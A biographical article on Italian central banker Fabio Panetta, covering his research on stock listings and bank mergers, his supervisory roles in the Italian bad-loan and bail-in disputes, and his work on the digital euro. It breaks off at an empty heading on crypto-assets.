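# The career of Fabio Panetta, economist and Governor of the Banca d'Italia

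## Education and research at the Banca d'Italia, 1982 to 2012

Fabio Panetta, born in Rome in 1959, is an Italian economist who has been Governor of the Banca d'Italia, Italy's central bank, since November 2023. Since June 2026 he has also chaired the board of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution through which central banks cooperate and set standards. He joined the Banca d'Italia as a researcher in 1985 and has worked there ever since, apart from nearly four years at the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt.

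### The Banca d'Italia and the Eurosystem

The Banca d'Italia carries out the euro area's monetary policy in Italy, supervises banks and does economic research. Unusually, its shareholders are Italian banks, insurers, foundations and pension funds, and can include banks it supervises. Each may hold up to 5% of its €7.5 billion capital. The statute in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Approvazione del nuovo statuto della Banca d'Italia* (2022) lets shareholders approve the accounts but gives them no say in the Bank's public functions, and it bars the Bank's officers from taking instructions from any outside body.

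A five-member Governing Board (Direttorio) runs the Bank. It consists of the Governor, the Director General and three Deputy Governors, who serve six-year terms, according to *People*, an appointments notice in the trade publication Central Banking. The Bank calls the Director General the Senior Deputy Governor in its English texts, and in older ones it calls a Deputy Governor a Deputy Director General.

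Italy's President appoints the Governor by decree, on the Prime Minister's proposal and after a cabinet decision. The Bank's Consiglio superiore, a council of thirteen outside members and the Governor, gives an opinion beforehand. The council fills the other four posts on the Governor's proposal, and a presidential decree must confirm each appointment.

The Banca d'Italia set Italy's interest rates until the end of 1998. That power passed to the ECB Governing Council when the euro was launched in January 1999. The Council consists of the governors of the euro countries' national central banks and the members of the ECB Executive Board, which runs the ECB day to day. The Board has six members, who each serve a single eight-year term. The ECB and the euro countries' national central banks form the Eurosystem.

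### Training and research posts

Panetta graduated in economics from LUISS, a private university in Rome, in 1982 and then took an MSc at the London School of Economics. He joined the Banca d'Italia's research department in 1985. London Business School's *LBS alumnus Fabio Panetta to be Bank of Italy governor* dates his doctorate in economics and finance to 1997, when he was already on the Bank's staff. He also taught at LUISS and at Rome's Tor Vergata university, according to Nomura's *Fabio Panetta*, a CV from his time as Deputy Governor.

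In 1999, when the Bank gave up its own monetary policy, Panetta became head of the research department's Monetary and Financial Division. He ran the Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy Department from 2007 to 2011, through the global financial crisis and into the euro area's debt crisis. In July 2011 he became managing director and coordinated the Bank's work on Eurosystem matters and financial stability. He also chaired the editorial committee of the Bank's Financial Stability Report from 2010 to 2012.

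From 2004, well before he held any senior office, Panetta attended meetings of the ECB Governing Council as the "accompanying person", an adviser without a vote, to Governor Antonio Fazio and then to Mario Draghi, who succeeded Fazio in January 2006. In those years he also published two books in Italian, one in 2004 on the transformation of Italian banking in the 1990s and one in 2006, with L. Cannari, on finance in the Mezzogiorno, Italy's poorer south.

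Richard Portes, a professor at London Business School, said in 2023 that Panetta "could have been a top academic". The remark comes from an alumni notice, where praise is expected, but Panetta's publication record lends it some support. His two best-known articles appeared in the *Journal of Finance* and the *American Economic Review*, among the most selective journals in their fields. Both relied on detailed records that the Banca d'Italia collected and few outside economists could have used.

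### Why companies list their shares

Many Italian companies large enough to list on the stock market stayed private, although the textbook reason for listing is that a growing company needs to sell shares to the public to pay for investment. In *Why Do Companies Go Public?* (1995), Pagano, Panetta and Zingales asked what set apart the few that did list, and what happened to them afterwards. The *Journal of Finance* published the article in February 1998.

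Because private companies disclose little, most earlier researchers had studied only listed companies. Pagano, Panetta and Zingales were able to study both by linking company accounts for 1982 to 1992 to the Central Credit Register, a Banca d'Italia database on what banks lend and at what rates. They estimated how a company's chance of listing in a given year depended on its size, growth, profits, debts and investment, and on how highly the stock market valued other companies in its industry. They then compared companies after listing with the same companies before listing and with companies that had stayed private.

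Large companies were more likely to list, as were companies in industries whose share prices were high relative to the book value of their assets. Companies tended to list after a period of heavy investment and growth. Investment did not rise after listing, contrary to the textbook account, and companies mostly used the listing to reduce the debts they had built up. Controlling shareholders often sold some of their own shares, and control of these companies later changed hands more often than at other companies.

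Bank credit became cheaper for companies that listed. A plausible reason is that a listed company has to publish more about itself and can turn to investors if its bank charges too much, which weakens the bank's bargaining position.

The link with share prices has two possible explanations. Investors may value an industry highly because it has good prospects, in which case companies would be expected to list and then invest. Or investors may be overpaying, which gives owners a reason to sell whatever their plans. The absence of an investment boom after listing favours overpricing, but a sample of 69 listings in one country can hardly settle the question. Cause and effect are also hard to separate because companies choose when to list. A change that follows a listing need not result from it, since an owner who expects worse years has a reason to sell before they arrive.

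Later researchers have built on the article and qualified it. Bancel and Mittoo (2009), in *Why European firms go public?*, described it as the only empirical study to have tested several of the theories directly. They surveyed European finance chiefs and concluded that no single theory explains why companies list, because companies want several things from a listing and their motives differ between countries. Larrain, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Performance and Commercialization Strategy*, addressed the problem of cause and effect by comparing companies in 16 European countries that completed a listing with others that attempted one and withdrew. This is a fairer comparison than one with companies that never tried to list.

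The claim that companies do not list in order to invest has proved the most open to revision. In the United States, private firms are more likely to list the more outside capital they need, which fits the textbook view better. *From Public to Internal Capital Markets* (2025) concerns companies that belong to a business group. Their own investment needs are less likely to be the motive for listing, but a listing eases the finances of their sister companies. The money may well pay for investment elsewhere in the group, which a researcher who tracks only the listed company would not see.

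### Why depositors may lose and then gain from a bank merger

Mergers and takeovers cut the number of Italian banks from 1,176 in 1989 to 867 in 1998. The Banca d'Italia had a practical interest in the consequences because it also enforced competition law in banking at the time. Most economists who had studied mergers between local competitors had found that they hurt customers. Focarelli and Panetta (2003), in *Are Mergers Beneficial To Consumers?*, suspected that these researchers had not tracked the effects for long enough.

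A bank merger pushes deposit rates down at first and up later. When two banks with branches in the same area combine, savers there have one fewer alternative, so the local manager can lower the rate at once. Cutting costs takes longer, because the new bank has to close overlapping branches, join its computer systems, retrain staff and get two workforces to cooperate. Most American bankers whom the Federal Reserve interviewed expected to need up to three years to achieve the full savings. Once its costs are down, the bank can afford to pay more for deposits, but someone who follows rates for only a year or two will miss this later effect.

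To test this, Focarelli and Panetta used the rates that banks paid households on current accounts between 1990 and 1998, province by province. Current accounts suited the purpose because a bank can change the rate at any time and a customer can leave without notice. Between 56 and 78 banks reported such rates in any one year, and they held about two-thirds of all deposits. The core of the analysis is a regression, which in simplified form reads:

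r = α + β₁M₀₋₂ + β₂M₃₊ + controls + error

Here r is the gap between a bank's deposit rate in a province and the three-month rate at which banks lend to each other. M₀₋₂ equals 1 in the year of a merger and the two years after it, if both partners already had branches in the province. M₃₊ equals 1 in the third to fifth years after the merger. The controls include the bank's size, costs and bad loans, the concentration of the local market, and fixed differences between provinces and between years. β₁ measures how much the merged bank's rate differs from other banks' rates in the first period, and β₂ measures the difference in the second. If Focarelli and Panetta were right, β₁ should be negative and β₂ positive.

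Both predictions held. The table gives their main estimates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Deposit rates relative to other banks | Merger year and next two years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Merged banks that had competed locally | −13.5 | +12.6 |
| Mergers large enough to breach US competition guidelines | −24.3 | +20 |
| Merged banks that had not competed locally | no change | +11.2 |
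| Merged banks that cut costs more than average | −10.8 | +16.1 |
| Merged banks that did not | −14.5 | no change |
| Rival banks in the same province | −2.4 | −6.0 |

The comparisons between groups are better evidence than the headline figures. In provinces where the merging banks had not competed, the merger gave them no new power over local savers. Rates there did not fall, and they later rose, as one would expect if lower costs were the reason. Among banks that had competed, only those that cut costs ended up paying higher rates. Focarelli and Panetta also considered whether merged banks gave worse service and had to pay higher rates to keep customers. The results barely changed when they added measures of service such as branches per inhabitant and staff per branch, though they conceded that they had no direct measure of customer satisfaction.

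On a deposit of $10,000, the gain is $12.60 a year, or about $252 as a lump sum if it lasts forever and is discounted at 5%. The lump sum leaves out the first three years, when the depositor loses slightly more each year than he or she later gains.

The data make the benefit to "consumers" suggested by the title look overstated. The register covered only deposits above €10,300, which excluded the smallest savers. Among the deposits it did cover, the early cut in deposit rates was about twice as large below €25,000 (18 basis points) as above (9.1). The table's last row shows that customers of rival banks also lost a little and did not get it back. Taken at face value, the long-run estimates imply that a province's depositors as a group gain only where the merged bank holds about a third of the deposits or more, a calculation that Focarelli and Panetta do not make.

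The *American Economic Review* published Focarelli and Panetta's paper in 2003, and later work on the United States has supported the mechanism more than the pattern of local prices. In *The Effect of Bank Mergers on Loan Prices*, Erel (2009) studied loans instead of deposits and found the same opposing effects of market power and efficiency. Mergers lowered what borrowers paid on average, and did so more where the banks' costs fell further, but borrowers could pay more where the merging banks' markets overlapped heavily.

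Granja and Paixão (2021) found in *Market Concentration and Uniform Pricing* that American banks pay nearly the same deposit rate at all their branches, and that after a merger this uniform pricing explains more of the change in rates than local concentration does. The Italian result may therefore not apply elsewhere. Focarelli and Panetta had foreseen this problem and checked for it, finding that in Italy in the 1990s a single bank's rates differed considerably from one province to another. Their estimates are credible for that market, but in a country where banks set one price for all their branches, a province-by-province comparison would pick up much less.

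### Borrowers' risk and capital requirements

*Do Mergers Improve Information?* (Panetta, Schivardi and Shum, 2009) examined whether mergers make banks better at judging who will repay. As Panetta and colleagues reasoned in a 2004 draft, a bank that knows its borrowers well will match each interest rate closely to the risk of default. The three economists had a measure of that risk which lenders could observe only imperfectly. They found that after a merger, risky borrowers paid higher rates and safe ones paid lower rates.

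The improvement seems to have come from better handling of information, and partly from heavier use of "hard" information, which a bank can put into figures. The merging banks' sharing of individual customers' files appears to have mattered less. Two customers of the same bank can therefore fare quite differently after a merger.

In his last major research project before he joined the Governing Board, Panetta moved from studying single banks to studying the economy as a whole. In *Monetary and macroprudential policies*, Angelini, Neri and Panetta (2011) examined how a central bank's interest-rate policy should fit together with capital requirements, the rules on how much of a bank's funding must come from its shareholders. The financial crisis had made this question urgent. Changes in interest rates affect lending, and so do capital requirements when an authority tightens them in a boom and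 relaxes them in a slump.

A later article, *The Interaction between Capital Requirements and Monetary Policy* (2014), contains the main results. The three economists built a model in which households, firms and banks react to one another over time, while the central bank and the authority that sets capital requirements each follow a simple rule. In normal times, when supply shocks drive the business cycle, active use of capital requirements adds little to what the central bank can do alone. If the two authorities do not cooperate, interest rates and capital requirements may swing more than they should.

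Angelini and colleagues found, however, that capital requirements steady the economy considerably when the shocks hit the supply of credit, whether or not the two authorities cooperate. These results come from a model, not from observing a policy in use. The case for active capital requirements depends on how often such credit shocks occur.

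## Deputy Governor, Director General and head of the insurance supervisor, 2012 to 2019

Panetta joined the Governing Board on 8 October 2012, during Italy's second recession in four years, and stayed until he left for the ECB at the end of 2019. The dates of his posts come mainly from the Italian news agency 9colonne, London Business School and the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
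| Deputy Governor | 8 October 2012 to 9 May 2019 |
| Governor's alternate on the ECB Governing Council | 2012 to September 2016 |
| Member of the joint board of IVASS, the insurance supervisor | From 1 January 2013 |
| Member of the Supervisory Board of the Single Supervisory Mechanism | 2014 to July 2019 |
| Member of the BIS board | 2016 to 2018 |
| Director General, and president of IVASS | 10 May to 31 December 2019 |

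The Single Supervisory Mechanism, the joint system for supervising euro-area banks, changed Panetta's job. When it started in November 2014, the ECB took over direct supervision of the largest Italian banks and left the smaller ones to the Banca d'Italia. Panetta sat on the Supervisory Board, where ECB officials and national supervisors prepare the system's decisions together, and he sometimes publicly disputed the supervisors' demands on Italian banks.

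### Recession, slow courts and bad loans

Italian output fell by almost 10% between 2008 and 2013, compared with about 2% in the euro area. Italian companies borrow mostly from banks, so company failures soon damaged the banks too. In his 2017 testimony to the Chamber of Deputies, *Seminario istituzionale sulle tematiche legate ai non performing loans*, Panetta blamed the recession for most of the bad loans, which borrowers had stopped repaying or seemed unlikely to repay in full. He conceded that some banks had also lent recklessly, and a few fraudulently.

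Slow courts made the problem larger. Panetta explained that a country that takes twice as long as its neighbour to close a bankruptcy will carry twice the stock of bad loans, even if the same amount goes bad each year. Italian bankruptcies took 7.6 years on average, ranging from 4.8 years in the judicial district of Trento to 15.4 in Messina.

Sergio Nicoletti Altimari, now a Deputy Governor, put the 2015 peak in non-performing loans at around €350 billion in *The Italian Financial System* (2026). That figure is before provisions, the losses that banks have already charged to their accounts. After provisions, the peak was €200 billion, in June 2015. Panetta preferred the net figure because it measures what banks can still lose. He added that borrowers who might yet resume payments owed more than half of the net total at the end of 2016.

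### How bail-in works

Many European governments had rescued banks with public money after 2008. Investors who expect a rescue will lend to a large bank cheaply, and its managers have less reason to avoid risk. EU legislators responded with the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, which introduced bail-in: a failing bank's shareholders and creditors must bear its losses before public money is used. Panetta set out the procedure for the Senate finance committee in October 2015, in *Indagine conoscitiva sul sistema bancario italiano nella prospettiva della vigilanza europea* (2015):

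1. The authorities establish that the bank is failing or likely to fail, and that no private solution is available.
2. They write down the bank's shares, and then its subordinated bonds, whose holders rank behind other creditors.
3. If this is not enough, they choose between ordinary liquidation and resolution, a special procedure that keeps the bank's essential services running. They may choose resolution only if the public interest requires it.
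4. In resolution, they can cancel ordinary unsecured bonds or turn them into shares. Households' and small firms' deposits come last, and only the part above €100,000 is at risk.
5. Once investors have absorbed losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's liabilities, a resolution fund financed by other banks can contribute up to 5%.

Deposits up to €100,000 are exempt, as are bonds backed by specific assets and very short-term deposits between banks. No creditor may fare worse than it would in a liquidation. At a bank with liabilities of €10 billion, investors would have to absorb €800 million of losses before the fund could cover any, and the fund could then cover at most €500 million.

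### The four banks of November 2015

On 22 November 2015 the Banca d'Italia put four small banks into resolution: Banca Marche, Banca Etruria, CariFerrara and CariChieti. The directive had entered Italian law six days earlier, but bail-in was not due to start until January 2016. An older rule, burden-sharing, still applied, and it required only shareholders and subordinated bondholders to take losses.

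They lost about €870 million, according to the Bank's own *Questions and answers on the solution of the crises* (2016). The resolution fund absorbed another €1.7 billion, and holders of ordinary bonds and large deposits lost nothing. About 10,500 investors held the €789 million of subordinated bonds, almost half of which belonged to institutions and professional investors. If nearly all the other holders were individuals, they lost roughly €40,000 each on average.

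Many other Italian savers were exposed in the same way. Retail investors held €31 billion of Italian banks' €59 billion in outstanding subordinated bonds. Salvatore Rossi, then Director General, replied to critics that the Bank had no power to ban the sale of a product. FIRSTonline, an Italian business news site, reported him as saying that the Governor, Ignazio Visco, had already called for an end to such sales at bank branches.

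The Italian authorities had wanted to use the banks' deposit protection fund, which would have spared the bondholders. The European Commission regarded that as state aid, even though the money came from banks, and its rules on state aid required subordinated creditors to share the losses. The EU's General Court rejected the Commission's reasoning in March 2019 in a similar case involving Tercas, another small bank, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2021.

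These bondholders lost their money because the banks had made bad loans and because the Commission ruled out a rescue at other banks' expense. The Bank's *Questions and answers* acknowledged that an ordinary liquidation would also have wiped them out, so bail-in is a poor explanation for their losses.

### Panetta's objections to bail-in

A month before the four banks entered resolution, Panetta told the Senate that he broadly agreed with the directive's aims and wanted Parliament to adopt it quickly. But he called resolution a last resort and urged the authorities to use their new powers flexibly, exempting some creditors if needed to prevent panic. He also pointed out that bail-in would cover bonds savers already owned, and that banks might have to pay more to borrow.

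By January 2016 he was asking Italian and European legislators to reconsider how and when they applied the rules, especially where exceptional events had weakened a whole banking system. He argued in *Finanza, rischi e crescita economica* (2016) that banks depend on savers' trust, and that if the state no longer backs a bank, savers may start to fear for deposits that the rules fully protect. He wanted companies to rely less on banks and more on investors, so he returned to a question he had researched in the 1990s, why so few Italian companies list their shares.

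FIRSTonline reported Rossi as saying that Italy had suffered most from the new rules because they arrived just as bad loans were building up at its banks. Panetta told investors in London in a 2018 speech, *Italian Banks*, that bank rescues had added 22% of GDP to public debt in Ireland, 7.2% in Germany and 4.6% in Spain. The Italian figure was about 0.8%, even after the state intervened at Monte dei Paschi di Siena and two banks in the Veneto in 2017.

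Those figures also weaken Italy's complaint, since its governments had spent little on the banks while the old rules still let them. The objection about timing is harder to dismiss, because someone who bought an ordinary bank bond in 2012 had no reason to expect a bail-in. Subordinated bondholders had always ranked behind other creditors, although many savers evidently did not know it. According to FIRSTonline, Visco later asked for the directive to be revised, and the Commission answered that it planned no changes.

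### How fast to sell bad loans

Panetta said in 2018 that cutting bad loans was "an uncontroversial policy objective", and he supported the guidance in which the ECB told large banks to draw up plans for doing so. But he objected to proposals that banks sell the loans quickly and all at once.

His argument started from the gap between what a bank can recover from a bad loan by waiting and what a buyer will pay for it. Italian banks had been recovering about 35% of the original value of loans to insolvent borrowers, close to the value in their accounts. The few specialist buyers wanted very high returns and offered less. If a bank values a €100 loan at €35 and sells it for €20, it loses €15 of capital. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further, the losses grow and the banks may have to lend less. Panetta concluded that there was a "speed limit" on selling bad loans, and that supervisors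 should go as close to it as they could without exceeding it.

He had a related worry about capital requirements. In *The Coordination of Micro and Macro-Prudential Supervision in Europe* (2016), he and Piergiorgio Alessandri warned that measures to make each bank safer can conflict with the needs of the economy in a downturn. He had studied this question in his earlier modelling work, and now applied it to actual supervisors. Panetta also complained that supervisors were preoccupied with loans, when euro-area banks held €6.8 trillion of complex financial instruments that were hard to value, about twelve times their net bad loans. The comparison is weak because the total adds assets to liabilities that may offset them, and because it sets instruments that are merely hard to value against loans that have already gone bad.

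Danièle Nouy, who chaired the Supervisory Board on which Panetta sat, took the opposite view of the timing. In *2018: If not now, when?*, a speech she gave a month before his in London, she said that the economy was as strong as it was likely to get, and that banks which waited would carry their bad loans into the next downturn. She was responding to an argument she had often heard, that fast reductions would hurt the recovery. In the meantime, she said, those loans reduced profits, took up staff time and undermined trust. In *Introductory remarks to the public hearing on the draft addendum* (2017), which she gave with Sharon Donnery, she had quoted an ECB finding that banks with many bad loans consistently lent less, which would mean that delay also hurt borrowers.

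The two sides came closest to a direct clash over deadlines. Nouy and Donnery proposed that banks should normally provide in full for a new bad loan after two years if it was unsecured, and after seven if it was fully secured. The average bankruptcy in Italy took more than seven years. Panetta said that, with such rules, the government needed to make an aggressive effort to speed up the courts. Roberto Gualtieri, the Italian who chaired the European Parliament's economic committee, objected that the ECB was making general law without the authority to do it. Nouy replied that the measure was within the ECB's powers, Reuters reported. The ECB then set deadlines for existing bad loans as well, as late as 2027 for the weakest banks, according to the trade publication GlobalCapital.

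Banks then disposed of bad loans faster than many had expected. They sold €30 billion in 2017, compared with about €5 billion a year over the previous five years. Net bad loans fell from 10.8% of lending in 2015 to 7.6% in 2017, as Carmelo Barbagallo, the Bank's head of supervision, reported in *Il sistema bancario italiano* (2018). By 2019 gross bad loans had more than halved. In May 2026 the net ratio was 1.28%, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *ABI Bulletin* (2026).

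This record supports Nouy's side more than Panetta's. Supervisors pushed hard, and the banks were still strong enough to keep lending through the pandemic. However, the banks did not sell everything at once, and a partial state guarantee helped to attract buyers, so the outcome does not show what the mass sale that Panetta feared would have done. His point about the courts has held up well. The IMF's *Italy Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2026) found that a large stock of the loans that banks moved off their balance sheets remains unresolved because debt recovery is still slow.

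### Criticism of the Bank's supervision

Critics in Italy accused the Banca d'Italia of having seen the trouble too late. In parliamentary testimony, Visco (2017) disputed the claim that the Bank had kept saying all was well and had underestimated the recession that began in 2011. Others asked why the Bank had not removed the four banks' managers sooner. It answered that the law allowed it to do so only after serious losses or irregularities.

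Panetta argued in the Bank's defence that it had acted as early as 2012, when it ordered inspections at twenty banking groups whose provisions looked low or had fallen. Provisions then began to rise again. But his testimony also gives the critics some support, because it shows that when the ECB examined the fifteen largest Italian banks in 2014, it found relatively few additional bad loans but required a larger increase in provisions than at other euro-area banks. The Bank seems to have been better at identifying bad loans than at making banks provide for the losses on them. Panetta shared responsibility for this as a member of the Governing Board.

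### The 2019 dispute and the presidency of IVASS

In early 2019 the Five Star Movement and the League, which governed Italy together, used the bank failures to attack the Bank's leadership. They also held up a second term for Luigi Federico Signorini, another Deputy Governor, which they could do because the decree that confirms an appointment goes through the cabinet. The finance minister, Giovanni Tria, defended the Bank's independence.

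Rossi then announced that he would not seek a second term as Director General. On 28 March the Bank named Panetta to succeed him and chose two new Deputy Governors, as Central Banking's *Bank of Italy confirms Panetta as senior deputy after clashes with government* reported. Signorini kept his seat. The government parties got some new board members, but the second-highest post went to a man who had worked at the Bank for 34 years and had sat on the board they were attacking.

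As Director General, Panetta was also president of IVASS, the insurance supervisor, because the law assigns that role to the Director General of the Banca d'Italia. Italy created IVASS in 2012 to replace an older insurance supervisor and bring insurance oversight closer to banking supervision. A joint board, made up of the Bank's Governing Board and two IVASS councillors, sets its strategy and takes its most important decisions. IVASS is still a separate institution, and in 2026 the IMF recommended that Italy merge it fully into the Bank to ease its shortage of resources.

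Panetta was president of the insurance supervisor for less than eight months, too short a time to reshape it. Any influence he had on Italian insurance supervision probably came more from his nearly seven years on the joint board. He stepped down as Director General and president on 31 December 2019 and joined the ECB's Executive Board the next day.

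## Member of the ECB Executive Board, 2020 to 2023

Panetta left the Executive Board at the end of October 2023, less than halfway through his eight-year term, to become Governor of the Banca d'Italia. While on the board, he oversaw the ECB's work on payments and led the Eurosystem's preparations for a digital euro, electronic central bank money that the public could use. He also took part in interest-rate decisions during the pandemic and the highest inflation in the euro's history.

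### A single candidate

The EU's national leaders, meeting as the European Council, appoint the members of the Executive Board. They act on a recommendation from the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. They must first consult the European Parliament and the ECB, but neither can block the choice.

In practice, governments often settle the appointment before the procedure starts. Benoît Cœuré of France was due to leave the Board at the end of 2019. Mario Draghi's term as ECB President ended that October, which would leave Italy without a seat, although by unwritten custom each of the largest euro countries holds one. Mário Centeno, who chaired the Eurogroup of euro-area finance ministers, said that no other government had put forward a name. Panetta was therefore almost certain to get the post, according to Central Banking's *Italian government nominates Panetta to senior ECB role*.

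The remaining steps took less than three months. Their dates come mainly from *European Central Bank*, a record of the procedure on the EU legislation tracker Parltrack, and from Agence Europe's *Fabio Panetta to replace Benoît Coeuré on Executive Board* (2019).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2019 | The Eurogroup backs Panetta |
| 10 October | The Council of the EU recommends him |
| 23 October | The ECB Governing Council raises no objection |
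| 3 December | Parliament's economic committee questions and endorses him |
| 17 December | The full Parliament adopts its opinion |
| 19 December | The European Council appoints him |
| 1 January 2020 | His term begins |

Parliament objected more to how governments chose candidates than to Panetta himself. Earlier in 2019, in its opinion on Philip Lane's nomination to the Board, it had demanded that governments respect gender balance the next time. On 26 September Irene Tinagli, chair of its economic committee, asked for a gender-balanced shortlist of at least two people. The Council of the EU's draft *Reply to the European Parliament ECON Chair's letter* (2019) noted that only one country puts forward a candidate for some vacancies. Officials wrote more bluntly in the covering note that the treaty entitles Parliament to an opinion on the recommended candidate and does not require a shortlist.

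The committee endorsed Panetta anyway and repeated its complaint in its report, *European Central Bank* (European Parliament, 2019). It had little leverage because its opinion was not binding and it accepted that he was qualified. The European Council appointed the German economist Isabel Schnabel to another vacancy on the same day as Panetta. She and Christine Lagarde, the new President, were the only women on the six-member Board.

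Board members divide the ECB's departments among themselves. The ECB's *Distribution of responsibilities among the Members of the Executive Board* (2020) gives Panetta international and European relations, market infrastructure and payments, banknotes, and the oversight of payment systems. Market infrastructure means the systems banks use to pay one another and settle securities trades. Schnabel received market operations, which included the ECB's bond purchases, and Francesco Canepa reported this as a diplomatic victory for Germany. Canepa counted her post and Panetta's role representing the ECB at international forums among the most coveted.

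### Why a central bank would issue a digital euro

Panetta began working on digital currency as soon as he joined the board. The ECB's *Calendar of Fabio Panetta, January 2020* (2020) lists a teleconference on the subject on 7 January and a meeting in Basel five days later. Facebook had announced plans for a private currency, Libra, in June 2019, and central banks were working out how to respond.

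Addressing the European Parliament in June 2022, Panetta based his main argument for a digital euro on the link between bank money and cash (*The digital euro and the evolution of the financial system*, 2022). The money in a current account is a commercial bank's promise to pay, and people trust it partly because they can exchange it at face value for banknotes, which are claims on the central bank. Only about 20% of the stock of cash was then used for payments, down from 35% fifteen years earlier. Panetta argued that if people came to pay only digitally and the central bank offered only cash, private money would lose the public money that anchors its value. He wanted to give people a digital equivalent of the banknote before that happened, though he conceded that the danger was "not imminent".

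His second argument concerned who controls European payments. Companies from outside Europe already dominated card and online payments, and large technology firms could use their huge customer bases to take more of the market. Other large economies might also issue digital currencies that foreigners would find convenient, which could weaken the euro's international role.

Panetta's argument that public money anchors private money is hard to test, because no country has yet done without public money. In Sweden few people pay with cash, yet a krona at one bank is still worth a krona at another, because supervision, deposit insurance and the central bank's settlement system also help keep their value equal. Panetta could answer that cash is still available there, even if few people use it. The disagreement is then about whether people must use public money daily for it to support private money,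 or whether it only needs to be available.

Events have given more support to the argument about control. When the digital euro won a vote in the European Parliament in June 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) described its aim as making the euro area less reliant on American credit cards while transatlantic relations were worsening.

### Banks as distributors and the holding limit

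The central bank would issue the digital euro, but people would get it through banks and other payment companies, which would sign up customers, check for money laundering and provide customer-facing services. Panetta also wanted the digital euro to be legal tender, so that people could use it anywhere. A means of payment becomes more useful as more people accept it, so a new one struggles to get started without a measure like this.

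Banks worried that a digital euro would draw away deposits. When a customer converts €1,000 of deposits into digital euros, the bank loses €1,000 of funding and must hand over the same amount of reserves, the money it keeps at the central bank. It can draw on spare reserves, obtain more from other banks, or borrow from the central bank against collateral. Each option can cost more than the deposit did. Households' and companies' overnight deposits made up around 40% of euro-area banks' liabilities, so a large shift could make credit more expensive. In a panic, savers could also move their money to the safety of the central bank within minutes.

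Panetta proposed two safeguards that he had worked out in 2020 with Ulrich Bindseil, an ECB colleague. One would limit how many digital euros each person could hold. The other, tiered remuneration, would apply a less attractive interest rate to holdings above a threshold. The European Commission's draft law of June 2023 ruled out paying interest on the digital euro, so the holding limit is now the main safeguard.

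His figures for the limit started from the total. Preliminary ECB analysis suggested that the financial system could absorb holdings of between €1 trillion and €1.5 trillion, an amount comparable to the banknotes in circulation. The euro area had about 340 million residents:

- 340 million × €3,000 = €1.02 trillion
- 340 million × €4,000 = €1.36 trillion

The full €1.5 trillion would have allowed about €4,400 per person, so his range of €3,000 to €4,000 left some margin. Deposwithdrawals would reach the totals only if every resident, including infants, held the maximum and took all of it from bank deposits. Digital euros that replaced banknotes would not reduce deposits. In November 2022 he again mentioned €3,000 as an example, according to The Block's *Digital euro may have transaction limits and store-of-value caps* (2022), but the ECB had not fixed a figure.

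A limit on digital euro holdings need not restrict the size of a payment. Under the "waterfall" that the ECB was studying, someone with a €3,000 limit who already held €2,900 could still receive €500. The system would keep €100 as digital euros and send the other €400 to the person's bank account.

Euro-area banks held more than €4 trillion of spare reserves in mid-2022, so the banking system as a whole could have met even the maximum outflow. Individual banks with few reserves might have struggled, and the surplus has since shrunk as the ECB has wound down its crisis measures. Panetta's advice to start cautiously and adjust the limit with experience therefore matters more now than when he gave it.

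### Objections from banks, economists and privacy advocates

Panetta had a reputation as a defender of Italian banks, but banks were among the critics of his work on the digital euro. Some economists thought banks had less to fear than they supposed. In slides for a policy panel, the ECB (2022) cited research by Andolfatto and by Chiu and colleagues which found that competition from a digital currency could lead banks to offer savers better terms and so attract more deposits. Panetta's own work on mergers had shown that banks with local market power paid depositors less, which makes this mechanism plausible. However, it works only if savers would seriously consider keeping their money in the digital currency instead. They would have little reason to do so with a digital euro that pays no interest and limits holdings to a few thousand euros, so the limit that protects bank deposits also removes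 most of this benefit.

Another objection, raised at a seminar in Prague in September 2022, was that private services already covered many of the planned uses of a digital euro. Eurofi's *Digital euro objectives and challenges* (2022) gives the example of Bizum, a Spanish service for payments between individuals that about half of Spain's adults used. Panetta argued that Europe lacked a European means of payment that worked throughout the euro area and for every kind of purchase. In *Bringing European payments to the next stage* (2022), a speech to the payment industry the day after his appearance in Parliament, he called the task "a public-private endeavour".

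That answer explains why Bizum is not enough, but a private network covering the whole euro area would also meet the need. Panetta knew of one such attempt from the start. The ECB's *Calendar of Fabio Panetta, February 2020* (2020) lists a meeting on the European Payments Initiative, a plan by large banks to build a European rival to the American card companies. Its service, Wero, did not start until 2024, and then only in a few countries. This slow progress supports the case for public action, although banks can reply that the prospect of a public competitor gave them less reason to invest.

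Privacy advocates feared that a central bank digital currency would let the authorities see what people buy. Panetta promised high standards of privacy and proposed lighter checks on small online payments and no monitoring of small in-person payments. He acknowledged that this would require changes to money-laundering law. Under the current design, only the payer and the payee would know the details of offline payments, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB enters next phase of digital euro development* (2026). Online payments cannot be as private while banks must check them for crime. *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro* (Pitz, 2026) still listed data protection and holding limits as unresolved in April 2026.

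### The digital euro in late 2026

In October 2023, days before Panetta left, the ECB moved from investigating the digital euro to preparing it. Piero Cipollone, another Italian, took his seat on the Board and his role in the project. The ECB began the present phase, technical preparation, in October 2025, but it cannot issue a digital euro without an EU law.

The European Parliament's economic committee adopted its position on the digital euro law on 23 June 2026 by 43 votes to 14, with one abstention. The text included individual holding limits, privacy safeguards and free use online and offline, according to the Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026). Three political groups on the right forced a vote of the full Parliament, which on 9 July backed talks with national governments by 416 votes to 169, with 22 abstentions. Bonini (2026) reported in *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* that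 the talks were due to start four days later.

A round of talks in November ended without a deal. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026) reported that it was still undecided whether people under sanctions could use the digital euro and what payments would cost. Earlier that month, an ECB official had said that Lagarde's early departure as President would not delay the project, citing a pledge by Brussels to agree the law by the end of the year, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026).

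The ECB has gone ahead with its preparations and plans a pilot in the second half of 2027. Staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks will pay with a "beta" version of the digital euro that is not legal tender. Merchants and 36 payment companies will also take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). The Eurosystem aims to be ready for a first issue in 2029 if the law passes in 2026. That date looks optimistic, because less than a month of 2026 remains and no agreement has been reported.

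### Crypto-assets and stablecoins

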